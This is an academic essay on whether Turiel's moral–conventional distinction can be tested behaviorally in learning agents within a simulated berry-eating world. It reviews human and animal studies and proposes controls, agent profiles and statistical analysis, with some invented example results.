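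Interviewers sometimes ask about the rule instead of the act. *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* (2011) lists as a separate question whether it would be all right to remove or alter a rule. In the proposed berry world, an experimenter could give one agent a lever that ends a taboo for everybody. An ideal selfish agent would end the blue taboo, because it could then eat blue berries for 2 extra points and nobody would take anything from it. But it would keep the red taboo, because if everybody ate red berries equally often, it would be a victim about as often as an eater, losing 6 points for every 2 it gained. Self-interest alone would therefore produce Turiel's pattern, so the experimenter must give the lever to an agent that can't be a victim.

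### Avoiding an act and judging it wrong

Even the full counterparts test an act instead of a judgment, and people's acts don't always match their judgments. Someone who never eats mushrooms may have no objection to others eating them, and people often do what they think is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1995 study in which the psychologist James Blair put Turiel-style questions to imprisoned offenders charged with murder or manslaughter. Those who were not psychopaths distinguished moral from conventional violations much as other adults do, which nobody could have inferred from their crimes.

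Among philosophers, internalists hold that a moral judgment motivates by itself, while externalists hold that it motivates only in combination with a desire. If the internalists are right, an agent that eats red berries without any reluctance can't be judging the act wrong. But neither side thinks that all reluctance comes from a moral judgment, so on either view an agent that leaves the berries alone may not be judging it wrong to eat them.

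A choice can also show a preference without showing that the agent thinks others are obliged to share it. Interviewers have run into this problem with children in northeastern Brazil. According to *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction*, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues described two cultures, one with the child's own rule and one without it, and asked whether one was doing the better thing. The children overwhelmingly chose the culture with their own rule. Larry Nucci and colleagues later asked children from the same area whether an act would be wrong for people whose culture had no rule about it. The children said hitting would be wrong, but they mostly didn't extend their own conventions, such as eating chicken with a fork, to other cultures. An agent's avoidance of red berries is closer to an answer to Haidt's question than to Nucci's, because it doesn't show whether the agent thinks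 eating them would be wrong for others who have no rule against it.

How an agent treats others who break a rule is better evidence, because disliking an act is not by itself a reason to stop others from doing it. In one experiment that Killen and Smetana (2015) review, three-year-olds watched a puppet destroy another puppet's picture. The children protested, told on the culprit and were kinder to the victim than when no picture had been destroyed.

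However, measuring children's protest still depends partly on language, because much of the protest is talk, including the words "must" and "wrong" that Hardecker and colleagues counted. Without the words, an observer has only acts such as blocking, reporting and helping, which can have many motives. In another experiment that Killen and Smetana discuss, children were less likely to help an adult who had harmed someone, but they may have been afraid of her.

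*The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* describes a study in Munich that measured protest and judgment in the same 93 children, at two and a half and again at three and a half. At the first visit, children who condemned moral violations mostly condemned conventional ones too, but the correlation between the two judgments fell from 0.78 to 0.30 over the year. Children who protested more against moral violations at the first visit also tended to do so at the second (β = 0.40), while protest against conventional violations was much less stable (β = 0.13). If protest were just another way of expressing judgment, one would expect the two measures to develop more alike.

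Some measures need no words. In *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, 66 children aged three and four and 64 undergraduates each watched a video of either a moral or a conventional violation, and pupil responses differed between the two. But a wider pupil is a sign of arousal, and neither arousal nor avoidance is a judgment about the act.

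### What animals do about violations

Research on other animals has to rely entirely on behavior, and the interpretation of that behavior depends on which animal loses out. Killen and Smetana cite experiments by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal in which capuchin monkeys reacted badly to unequal rewards. Some refused to take part after seeing another monkey get a better reward for the same effort. Their refusal may show an early form of concern with fairness, but these monkeys were the ones that had received less, and an animal that cared only about its own share could behave the same way.

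In 2012, Katrin Riedl and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees punish theft from others as well as theft from themselves. A chimpanzee could pull a rope to make a thief's food fall out of reach. Dominant animals did this when the thief had taken their own food, but not when it had taken another chimpanzee's, even if the victim was their relative. By this measure, they retaliated but did not enforce a rule on another's behalf. Three-year-olds who protest over a puppet's picture do seem to enforce a rule on another's behalf.

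Animals can also take up arbitrary local habits. In 2013, Erica van de Waal and colleagues reported giving groups of wild vervet monkeys pink and blue corn, one color of which tasted bitter at first. The groups kept avoiding that color after the bitterness had gone. When males moved to a group with the opposite preference, nearly all of them switched to the local color. This closely resembles moving an agent between berry worlds, and the monkeys treated the color as a matter of local practice. But no monkey punished another for eating the wrong corn, so the habit was not a norm in the sense used for learning agents, and the study included no harmful act for comparison. No animal experiment appears to have matched a harm rule with an arbitrary one.

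### Supposing a case and being in it

A test can put an agent in a distant place instead of describing the place to it, but this method does not work for the past. Even a perfect copy of an earlier world would show only what the agent does there now, while the question about grandparents is meant to find out how the agent judges what other people did then.

An experimenter can imitate a hypothetical question by giving a frozen copy of the agent an invented observation, such as a red berry on a map with no patrol, and reading off the probability of each action. Thousands of such cases take seconds to run. But the network processes the invented scene exactly as it would a real one, and nothing marks the scene as hypothetical. Some agents do handle situations that aren't real, because they plan by simulating what might happen next. However, they use these simulations to choose their own next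 action, not to evaluate what somebody else did long ago.

Small children may find some suppositions hard too. *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* summarizes a 1990 study of toddlers by Judith Smetana and Julie Braeges. At two and a half, children were more likely to say that hitting was wrong both at home and at another day care than to say this about breaking a convention, such as not putting toys away. They did not yet distinguish the two kinds of act on any other criterion in the study. By about three and a half, they also distinguished them by seriousness and by whether the act's wrongness depended on a rule.

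The criterion that appeared first thus translates well into behavior. It may have appeared first because a two-year-old knows her home and can easily picture another day care, while a day care without a rule against hitting is harder to imagine. Smetana and colleagues similarly expected that children could judge generality simply from watching social interactions, but that the questions about rules and authority would be tied to *theory of mind*, the understanding of what others believe and want. Their results were mixed. Children who judged moral violations more independent of authority had a more advanced theory of mind six months later. But a more advanced theory of mind at first predicted judgments that moral violations depended more on rules, and only later that they depended less.

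Adults also differ in this skill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin argued in 2014 that some people call a convention wrong everywhere because they have trouble imagining a society without it. A person must set aside familiar customs to see that wearing pajamas to work causes trouble only where people expect other clothes.

They tested this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Among 572 American adults, those with lower scores were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a country where everyone had agreed that it was fine (r = −0.14). Scores were unrelated to judgments about selling counterfeit concert tickets (r = 0.002). The pajama correlation is small, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation, and it did not reappear in a second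 sample of 126 people, only 13.5 percent of whom called the act wrong in the other country. The researchers also speculated that the same weakness explains why poorer participants in Haidt's studies moralized more acts. According to the encyclopedia, they could have tested this by collecting data from both richer and poorer people, but didn't.

If they are even partly right, the interview measures how well people can suppose things as well as their attitudes to rules. A behavioral test avoids this because it moves the agent to another group, so the agent doesn't have to imagine being there. But an agent that doesn't notice the new group's rules keeps avoiding blue berries, much as an interviewee who can't set aside the local dress code keeps condemning pajamas. Either failure makes an arbitrary rule look moral. The results for the harm rule don't reveal either failure, because the expected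 answer is the same in both groups.

### Causes and reasons

The experiments with shields and plates can establish that the victim's loss causes an agent to avoid red berries. When a child says that hitting is wrong because it hurts, she also offers a reason, which a listener can accept or dispute. *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* starts from the idea that moral justifications work by appealing to values that speaker and listener share. An agent that cannot communicate cannot offer a listener such a justification, so we cannot test it on this criterion.

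Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, examine reinforcement learning using metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral, prudential and other norms have in common. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Whiting's view that reasons explain why someone ought to act in a certain way, justify the act, and guide people who are deciding what to do. A cause of behavior need not do any of these. For example, the shields help explain why the agent *does* avoid red berries, but not why it *ought* to.

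Knoks and Slavkovik repeat a complaint, which they credit to Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, that agents trained on human feedback can offer no real justification beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". Turiel's interviewers look for a difference between the reasons a child gives about hitting and about pajamas. This answer would not reveal such a difference, because it would apply equally to red berries and blue ones. It would also be true of an agent that had learned to steal because the patrol rarely caught thieves.

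The problem arises because the reward given to the learning algorithm doesn't distinguish the reasons for avoiding a berry. If an agent's reward includes half of its victim's loss, a yellow berry leaves it 1 point worse off than an ordinary one. A harmless berry worth 2 extra points, but with a guaranteed fine of 3, also leaves it 1 point worse off. Both lower the reward by the same amount, although the first loss reflects an injury to someone else and the second a penalty to the agent. The network can still learn to tell the berries apart from what it observes.

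Knoks and Slavkovik make a more general version of this point. They argue that there are usually different kinds of reasons for and against an act, and that these can't always be added up like numbers. They therefore prefer designs with a separate reward for each value, such as those of Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. In the berry world, one signal could represent fines and another the victims' losses, and the experimenter could record which signal decided each choice. However, Rodriguez-Soto's agents always rank their values in the same order, whereas most philosophers think the order can depend on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another case a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. The separate signals would also have meaning mainly for the designer, because to the agent "harm" would be just another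 column of numbers.

It matters which feature an agent responds to, even when it chooses correctly. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, a person who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, but one who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does not. An agent that avoids red berries because of the squares is rather like the second donor. Experiments with striped shields can expose such an agent, and so can rule out some wrong reasons. But experiments can't show that an agent that tracks the loss takes the loss to count against the act, as the first donor takes people's deaths to count in favor of giving.

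### Is there anything to classify?

On a strict view, these gaps mean that Turiel's test does not apply to agents that only act. The interviewer classifies a child's judgment that an act is wrong. An agent that leaves berries alone has made no judgment to classify as moral or conventional, even if its behavior fits the pattern.

On a functional view, if a state of the agent responds to harm, persists when the authority changes, extends to strangers and leads the agent to stop others, then it functions as a moral judgment, and it would be odd not to call it one because the agent can't talk. This view fits how people treat toddlers, who seem to have some grasp of these matters before they can explain them. It also fits a practical interest in machines. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders define a moral agent as anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil. Knoks and Slavkovik treat this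 definition as a stipulation, but agree that even very simple agents can harm people and that we should design them not to.

Very simple mechanisms are a problem for the functional view because they can meet its criteria. A programmer could write a patrol that fines anyone who causes a loss, in any group, whatever the permission panel shows. Its sanctions would be independent of authority, general and sensitive to harm, but the patrol would be a single line of code. A defender can reply that a judgment has to belong to a richer set of abilities. The agent should recognize harms it has never encountered, as with the metal plates, and stop avoiding an act when it learns that the act hurts nobody. That demand is reasonable, but nobody has said how rich the set of abilities must be.

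The strict view seems right about what Turiel's interview classifies, and the functional view seems right about what an experimenter can usefully measure in a berry world. The experimenter can report a definite finding, such as that an agent's restraint depends on harm and not on authority, without claiming that the agent judges anything.

### Agents that can answer questions

Agents built on language models can both act and answer questions. In NormGym, they already write down their guess at the hidden norm as they move around the café. An experimenter could also give them Turiel's whole interview about the world they act in. Their answers would help to check the behavioral measures, which otherwise have no independent standard.

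A language-model agent could play in a version of the berry world until it knows what each berry does and which ones bring fines. The experimenter would then make two copies of the agent. One would answer Turiel's questions about red and blue berries, and the other would face the corresponding changes in the world, such as a missing patrol or a new group. Using separate copies prevents the interview from influencing the behavior. The experimenter would repeat this with many different agents and check whether those that distinguish red from blue in the interview also distinguish them in behavior, as measured by their contrast scores. Answers about one criterion should match behavior on that criterion more closely than behavior on the others. If answers about authority predicted behavior after a move to a new group just as well as behavior without the patrol, the answers and the behavior might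 both reflect only a general tendency to follow rules.

If every model gives the textbook answer that red is wrong everywhere, the interview can't predict how their behavior will differ. Even when answers vary, they shouldn't be expected to match behavior perfectly, since the two are only loosely connected in people. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 imprisoned offenders a version of the moral–conventional task, with a forced choice that made it harder to answer just to make an impression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict their performance on the task, although psychopaths often behave antisocially.

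The larger problem is that language models' training text is full of people condemning violence and joking about dress codes, and it very probably includes Turiel's own examples. A model can therefore give the expected answers about swings and pajamas without drawing on anything that guides its actions. Liga and colleagues' models could name the type of norm involved but made little use of it in their verdicts, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

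Unfamiliar acts would help somewhat. Killen and Smetana describe a 1985 experiment in which Smetana told three-year-olds about acts with nonsense names. The children made moral judgments when she described an act as wrong across contexts and as affecting others' welfare. They made conventional judgments when adults prohibited the act only in some contexts and it hurt nobody. Berries with invented names would similarly prevent a model from recalling a verdict on a familiar act. But a model that sees another agent lose 6 points will probably recognize this as harm, and its training text contains a great deal about how people regard harm.

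Training on text also weakens a positive result. If a model classifies eating red berries as wrong and also avoids them, the same text may have produced both the answer and the restraint. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that restraint indicates anything like a judgment in the agents the behavioral tests are for, which are small networks trained without text.

Changing the behavior directly would be more informative than looking for a correlation. The experimenter could train copies of one model in the berry world by reward alone, including the victims' losses in the reward for only half of the copies. If training worked, the two halves would behave differently once the fines stopped. If their interview answers differed in the same way, that would be good evidence that answers and behavior have a common basis in the model. If all the copies still called it wrong to eat red berries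 while half of them ate the berries freely, the answers probably came from the training text. But this result would also fit a model that judges the act wrong and does it anyway.

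## Whether the criteria hold together and how to read an agent's results

Turiel's interviewers can classify a child's view of an act only if her answers all fit the moral pattern or all fit the conventional one. If she says that hitting is still wrong when the teacher allows it but would be fine in another country, her answers fit neither pattern. A learning agent could easily produce such a mixture, for example by keeping the harm rule after the patrol leaves but dropping it in a new group. How to interpret that result depends on whether the criteria measure one thing or several.

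### Moral judgment as a natural kind

A definition of moral judgment would settle the matter, but *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (Stich, 2019) recounts how philosophers tried for some three decades to agree on one and failed.

The *natural-kind defense* of Turiel's test does not require a definition of moral judgment. People could recognize gold long before chemists knew what made it gold. They started from clear samples, looked for properties that the samples shared and other metals lacked, and used those properties to decide doubtful cases. Turiel's group arguably did the same with judgments. They started from acts that nearly everyone would call moral violations, and found that people judge these acts wrong regardless of what authorities permit or where the acts occur. If these features regularly occur together, and for a reason, researchers can use them to identify moral judgments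 in less obvious cases.

Kumar (2015), in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, developed this idea. On his account, people think of a moral wrong as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. "Objective" here means that when two people disagree about the act, at least one must be mistaken. The four features form a *homeostatic property cluster*, a set of properties that tend to reinforce one another because of some underlying mechanism. Biologists can describe a species this way, since its members share many traits through common descent but an unusual member may lack one. Similarly, a judgment with three of the four features is an atypical moral judgment, and one with fewer may be a borderline case.

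The list leaves out harm because, Kumar argues, the reason a person gives for a judgment can't be part of the concept of morality. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong because God forbids it still has a view about morality.

Kumar cites Smetana's experiment with nonsense words among the evidence that the features reinforce one another. Children who heard that an act was wrong both at home and at school tended to conclude that it was also serious and independent of authority. But the acts they judged moral also affected other people's welfare, so the children may have inferred the other features from the harm.

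To explain why the features occur together, Kumar borrows Shaun Nichols's suggestion that emotional responses during childhood link them. In the berry world, the weight $w$ that an ideal agent gives to a victim's loss would link them. A high enough $w$ makes the agent keep the harm rule when the patrol leaves, keep it in a new group, and require a larger reward to break it. In an agent without such a weight, nothing links these three results.

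### Harms that people sometimes excuse

Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues suspected that the criteria seemed to go together only because researchers kept asking about schoolyard misdeeds. Even James Blair's study of convicted killers had used children's misdeeds. For *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, they recruited 1,635 adults online and showed each person one pair of stories from nine sets. The paired stories described the same kind of act at different times or places, or with and without an authority's permission. After each story, participants said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9.

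In one pair of scenarios, a ship's officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes, either in 2004 or 300 years ago, when whipping was common and legal. According to Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, roughly 10 percent of people accepted the whipping set in 2004, and over 50 percent accepted the one set 300 years ago. A pair about slavery produced a much smaller difference, with 7 percent saying slavery was OK in the American South and 11 percent saying it was OK in ancient Greece and Rome (p = 0.021).

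Six sets varied permission:

| Act | Said it was OK when prohibited | Said it was OK when not prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing military trainees in a mock interrogation | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping a sailor | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

Permission made a clear difference in every case, but a majority accepted the harm only for the first two acts. Kelly and colleagues also included no ordinary conventional violation for comparison, so they measured, in effect, one half of a contrast score. If permission had raised acceptance of wearing pajamas to school from 10 to 95 percent, even the result for hitting would have fit Turiel's prediction that permission changes judgments about harm less than judgments about convention.

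Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, objected that seven of the nine sets mix harm with something else. In four of them, the victim is being punished, as with the sailor who was drunk on watch and the pupil who had been hitting other children. Many people who think that nobody may authorize harm to the innocent also think that an authority may decide whether to allow corporal punishment. *Folk Moral Objectivism* gives this some support, since its participants treated harmful acts as objectively wrong much more often when the acts were unjust.

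Rosas's other complaint applies to all six sets in the table. When a teacher permits hitting, a rule against hurting people conflicts with a rule about respecting the teacher's decisions, and an answer of "OK" may mean only that hitting breaks no school rule. Rosas prefers to ask whether the authority would be wrong to change the rule. In Larry Nucci's interviews, more than 90 percent of Catholic youths said it would be wrong for religious authorities to remove rules against stealing or harming others. Only 40 percent said it would be wrong for the Pope to remove rules on religious or sexual behavior.

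The point about punishment is persuasive, though Rosas had not tested it. The point about mixed rules is less persuasive, because Turiel's own question about the teacher creates the same conflict, and children in the early studies mostly still said that hitting was wrong. It also doesn't explain the difference between hitting and hair-pulling, which Rosas himself takes as a sign of some uncontrolled factor.

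The berry world avoids the first problem because the environment picks victims at random, so they have done nothing to deserve their loss. A permission panel can't entirely avoid the second problem, but removing the patrol without giving permission helps, since no authority has then approved the act.

Kumar makes a more general reply. People may think that whipping is always bad but that discipline mattered more on an eighteenth-century ship. A cluster can also have exceptions, so a few cases chosen because they seemed likely to break the pattern are weak evidence against it. According to Kumar, critics would need to show that, across a fair range of judgments, the features don't occur together significantly more often than not. That standard is reasonable, but it also applies to the studies that support the cluster, which also used selected cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy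 calls the success of the natural-kind defense an open question.

### Distant times and places

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, avoided most of the ambiguity about punishment. They wrote seven stories about plain injustice, including a man who steals a stranger's money, one who beats his wife without provocation and one who rapes a woman he doesn't know. They read these to 237 adults in five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, a Ukrainian village and urban California. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again supposing, in turn, that a local authority had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened in a faraway society.

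In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad when they were long ago or far away. An authority's consent had the same effect in four societies, and the other three showed a weaker trend in that direction. Fessler and colleagues had predicted this on evolutionary grounds, because condemning a neighbor can deter future offenses and improve one's reputation in a way that condemning a stranger from another century does not.

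Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa replied that the data supported Turiel, because only a minority of participants softened their ratings and even fewer stopped calling the act wrong. In *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) answered that the direction of the changes mattered more than their number. Averaged across societies, participants who softened their judgment outnumbered those who hardened it by more than four to one when an authority consented to the act, nine to one when it took place in the past and eleven to one when it took place far away. When they reduced the scale to "bad" and "not bad", the effect still appeared in six of the seven societies.

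Part of that imbalance may come from the scale. Anyone who first answered "extremely bad" could only move toward the milder end, so even careless answers would produce more softening than hardening. Similarly, if an agent almost never eats red berries, its violation rate can rise but can hardly fall.

Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, repeated the study in Los Angeles and Seoul with a finer scale, on which 1 meant extremely bad and 5 meant neither good nor bad.

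| | Los Angeles (69 people) | Seoul (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| Community leaders say it is not bad | 2.43 | 2.38 |
| Long ago | 2.31 | 2.64 |
| Far away | 2.23 | 2.61 |

These changes are all statistically reliable but small, and the average person still thought the acts were very bad. Piazza and Sousa therefore seem right that most people pass Turiel's test of whether an act stays wrong. Fessler and colleagues seem right that distance and permission affect how wrong it seems. An experimenter who reported only whether an agent "kept" the harm rule would miss a weakening of the rule, and one who reported only a change in the agent's violation rate could make a small weakening look like the loss of the rule.

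### Harmless acts that people condemn everywhere

Other critics have tried to separate the criteria from harm. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) interviewed people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre and much poorer Recife. Besides the family that eats its dead dog, their stories included a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret and a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. After each story they asked whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife were the most likely to treat such acts as moral violations and people in Philadelphia the least, but social class made a bigger difference than city. The two questions they used to classify the acts did not ask about authority.

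Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues filled that gap in studies of Mongolian and Chinese participants, published in 2016 and 2020. They used questions close to Turiel's to ask about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they had called harmless.

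Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb had found a similar case in 1991. Many American students judged incest wrong in every country, whatever the law said. They mostly justified this by appealing to custom or to what is natural or normal, and seldom mentioned harm. Turiel and colleagues reserved the word "moral" for clearer cases, which preserves the link between morality and harm by definition.

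These findings threaten a different claim from the one Kelly and colleagues attacked. If Mongolian participants think that defiling a temple is wrong everywhere and under any authority, then their judgment meets the criteria of authority independence and generality without involving harm. Kumar can accept this because he left harm out of his cluster. Turiel can't, unless these participants did see a victim, as he argued Shweder's Hindu participants did. The problem cases for Kumar's cluster are the religious rules and table manners that people treat as independent of authority but not as general.

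Sackris goes further and concludes that people draw no meaningful distinction between moral and conventional violations. He argues that if people made moral judgments in a special way, brain research should have found activity specific to those judgments, but it has found only general-purpose processes. The one study he knows of that compared the two kinds of violation found that both engaged largely the same brain areas. His conclusion doesn't follow, because a network can draw a distinction without having a separate part for each side of it. Liga and colleagues' language models used largely the same components to judge cruelty and rudeness, yet could still tell the two apart.

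### Blair's prisoners

Kumar also cites psychopaths as evidence for the cluster, because they seemed to lack several of its features at once. That evidence comes mainly from Blair's 1995 study, which compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten others and found that the psychopaths responded to moral and conventional violations in the same way.

The philosopher Neil Levy took this to mean that for a psychopath all offenses are merely conventional, but a prisoner can treat all rules alike in two ways. One might say that permission makes everything acceptable, including hitting. Another might say that nothing is acceptable, not even chewing gum in class when the teacher allows it. Neither distinguishes the two kinds of violation, but the second appears to have unusually high standards, and prisoners have an obvious motive to give that impression.

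The forced choice in Aharoni and colleagues' 2012 study made such answers less useful, and psychopathy scores did not predict performance among the 109 offenders. The researchers changed both the format and the sample size, and either change could have removed the deficit. A study with only ten people in each group is likely to detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations, and chance can make a small difference look large. Sackris cites a 2020 review of behavioral studies that likewise found no consistent evidence that psychopaths have impaired moral judgment.

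An agent that avoids both red and blue berries after the patrol leaves resembles the prisoner who condemns everything. Its contrast score is zero, the same as that of an agent that eats both. The room with two exits is the behavioral version of a forced choice, because the agent has to eat one of the two berries to leave. It can reveal a preference in an agent that otherwise avoids both.

### Predicted profiles

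If the criteria don't reliably go together in people, experimenters shouldn't assume that they do in a small network. The result to report is therefore an agent's profile, with a separate score for each criterion, instead of a single pass mark. The predictions below are for five ideal agents in the proposed berry world:

- A **reward maximizer** cares only about its own reward and knows the current chance of a fine.
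- A **learner of sanctions** goes on expecting fines for whatever its group used to punish, much as the Classifier Norm Model does once its classifier is frozen.
- A **rule inducer** infers rules from what others do, and attaches the same cost to breaking each one.
- An **overtrained agent** has had much more practice with the harm rule than with the arbitrary rule.
- An **other-regarding agent** gives a victim's loss half the weight of its own ($w=0.5$).

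A minus sign means the harm rule weakened less than the arbitrary one, and a plus sign means it weakened more. In the last column, victims put on the gray shields that protect them from loss, while taboo berries are worth 7 points more than ordinary ones. Bold type marks false positives.

| Agent | Patrol leaves | New group whose natives eat everything | Payment rises from 2 to 7 points | Gray shields |
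|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | 0, breaks both rules | 0, breaks both | 0, breaks both | 0, no change |
| Learner of sanctions | 0, keeps both | 0, keeps both | 0, breaks both | 0, no change |
| Rule inducer | 0, keeps both while others do | 0, breaks both | 0, breaks both | 0, no change |
| Overtrained agent | **−** | **− or 0** | **−** | 0, no change |
| Other-regarding agent | − | − | − | + |

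The first three agents all score zero on every test, so they can be distinguished only by what they do with both rules. The overtrained agent may match the other-regarding one on three of the four tests, depending on whether its habit carries over to unfamiliar places, so only the shield test reliably separates them.

The table assumes that every control is in place. Without them, the other agents can look moral too.

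| What looks moral | What may be behind it | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm rule outlasts the patrol | A learner of sanctions would keep any old rule | Test the arbitrary rule as well |
| The harm rule outlasts the patrol, and the arbitrary one doesn't | An overtrained agent has had more practice with it | Overtrain the arbitrary rule in other populations |
| The agent avoids red berries in a new group | A rule inducer has seen most groups forbid them | Make an arbitrary rule equally common, and let the agent watch the natives |
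| Red berries have a higher price | A learner of sanctions remembers heavier fines | Swap the heavy and light fines |
| The agent spares others without a patrol | A reward maximizer fears retaliation | Use victims that can't retaliate |
| The agent shows the whole moral pattern | It dislikes the square that marks a loss | Use striped shields, which stop the loss but not the square |

Experimenters could also use the agents to test Kumar's question, by checking whether populations with a strongly negative score on one criterion tend to have strongly negative scores on the others. They would have to compare agents with the same kind of reward, because a sample that is half selfish and half other-regarding will show a strong correlation just from the designer's choice of two extreme groups. The check also requires many populations. With 20 of them, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible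 with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77.

### Counting populations

Agents that train together tend to have similar scores, so 12 agents from one population provide less information than 12 agents from 12 populations. A standard formula gives the number of independent agents that a sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of populations, $m$ is the number of agents in each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of agents from the same population. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations of 12 agents for each condition with taboos, or 180 agents. If $\rho$ were 0.5, these would be worth

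$$\frac{180}{1+11\times 0.5}\approx 28$$

independent agents. An analysis that treated all 180 as independent would make the margin of error about two and a half times too small. The simple remedy is to average the scores within each population and analyze the 15 averages. Testing the same agents thousands of times makes each average more precise but does not add a single population.

Experimenters should fix several choices before they see any results, including the smallest score that matters (say, 10 percentage points) and which populations to leave out. Fessler and colleagues offer a good model for exclusions. They quizzed participants on each story and analyzed only the cases where someone had first rated the act bad or extremely bad, about 95 percent of them, since people can't weaken a condemnation they never made.

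For agents, the equivalent is evidence that they learned both rules, which the berries' prices can provide. Red and yellow berries do the same harm, so any difference between their prices must come from the rule. The same goes for blue and white berries. With the standard fines, each difference should be about 5.7 points. If either difference is close to zero, the population hasn't learned that rule, and its contrast scores are meaningless. Violation rates alone aren't enough, because an other-regarding agent avoids red berries with or without a rule.

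Exclusions can also hide inconvenient results, so it helps to rerun the analysis with everyone included. Holbrook and colleagues did this after dropping six of their 75 American participants, and found the same overall pattern. But they had not registered their plan in advance and did not correct for multiple comparisons. A profile needs this correction because, with four independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, an agent with no real differences has a 19 percent chance of appearing to have at least one.

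A score near zero is evidence of no difference only if the agents had learned both rules, they could tell that something had changed, and the margin of error is small enough to rule out a difference that matters. If the score is 0, an interval from −4 to 4 points meets the last condition, but an interval from −40 to 40 means the experiment was too small.

### Reading one profile

Suppose an experimenter trains 20 populations and gets the following invented results. The threshold, set in advance, is 10 points either way.

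| Test | Red (harm rule) | Blue (arbitrary rule) | Contrast score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol leaves | 4% → 27% | 5% → 62% | −34 | −45 to −23 |
| New group whose natives eat everything | 4% → 60% | 5% → 64% | −3 | −9 to 3 |
| Payment rises from 2 to 7 points | 4% → 38% | 5% → 68% | −29 | −40 to −18 |
| Gray shields, at 7 points | 38% → 40% | 68% → 68% | +2 | −4 to 8 |

These agents would score two out of four on a simple pass mark, but that doesn't put them halfway to a moral distinction, because nothing in these results suggests that a victim's loss matters to them. Shielding the victims made no difference, and the interval rules out an effect of 10 points. The agents had evidently learned what the shields do, because their networks stopped predicting a square whenever their neighbors wore them. They also ate yellow berries, which hurt others but carry no fine, about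 as often as white ones (70 and 71 percent).

Another explanation is that the agents learned both rules but learned the harm rule too strongly. They treated blue berries as 5.7 points worse than white ones, as they should, but red berries as 8 points worse than yellow ones. The training records confirm this, showing an average of 310 fines per agent for red berries and 190 for blue. The harmful taboo berries were closer to where the agents start on the maps, so the agents tried them more often early on.

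This looks like a habit that depends on familiar surroundings. It continued after the patrol ended and increased the reward agents needed before they would eat red berries, but it disappeared in a new group. The next step is to correct the maps and train new populations. If habit is the whole explanation, the scores of −34 and −29 should shrink to about zero. If they don't, something other than the extra practice distinguishes the harm rule, and the experimenter must look for another difference between the two berries.
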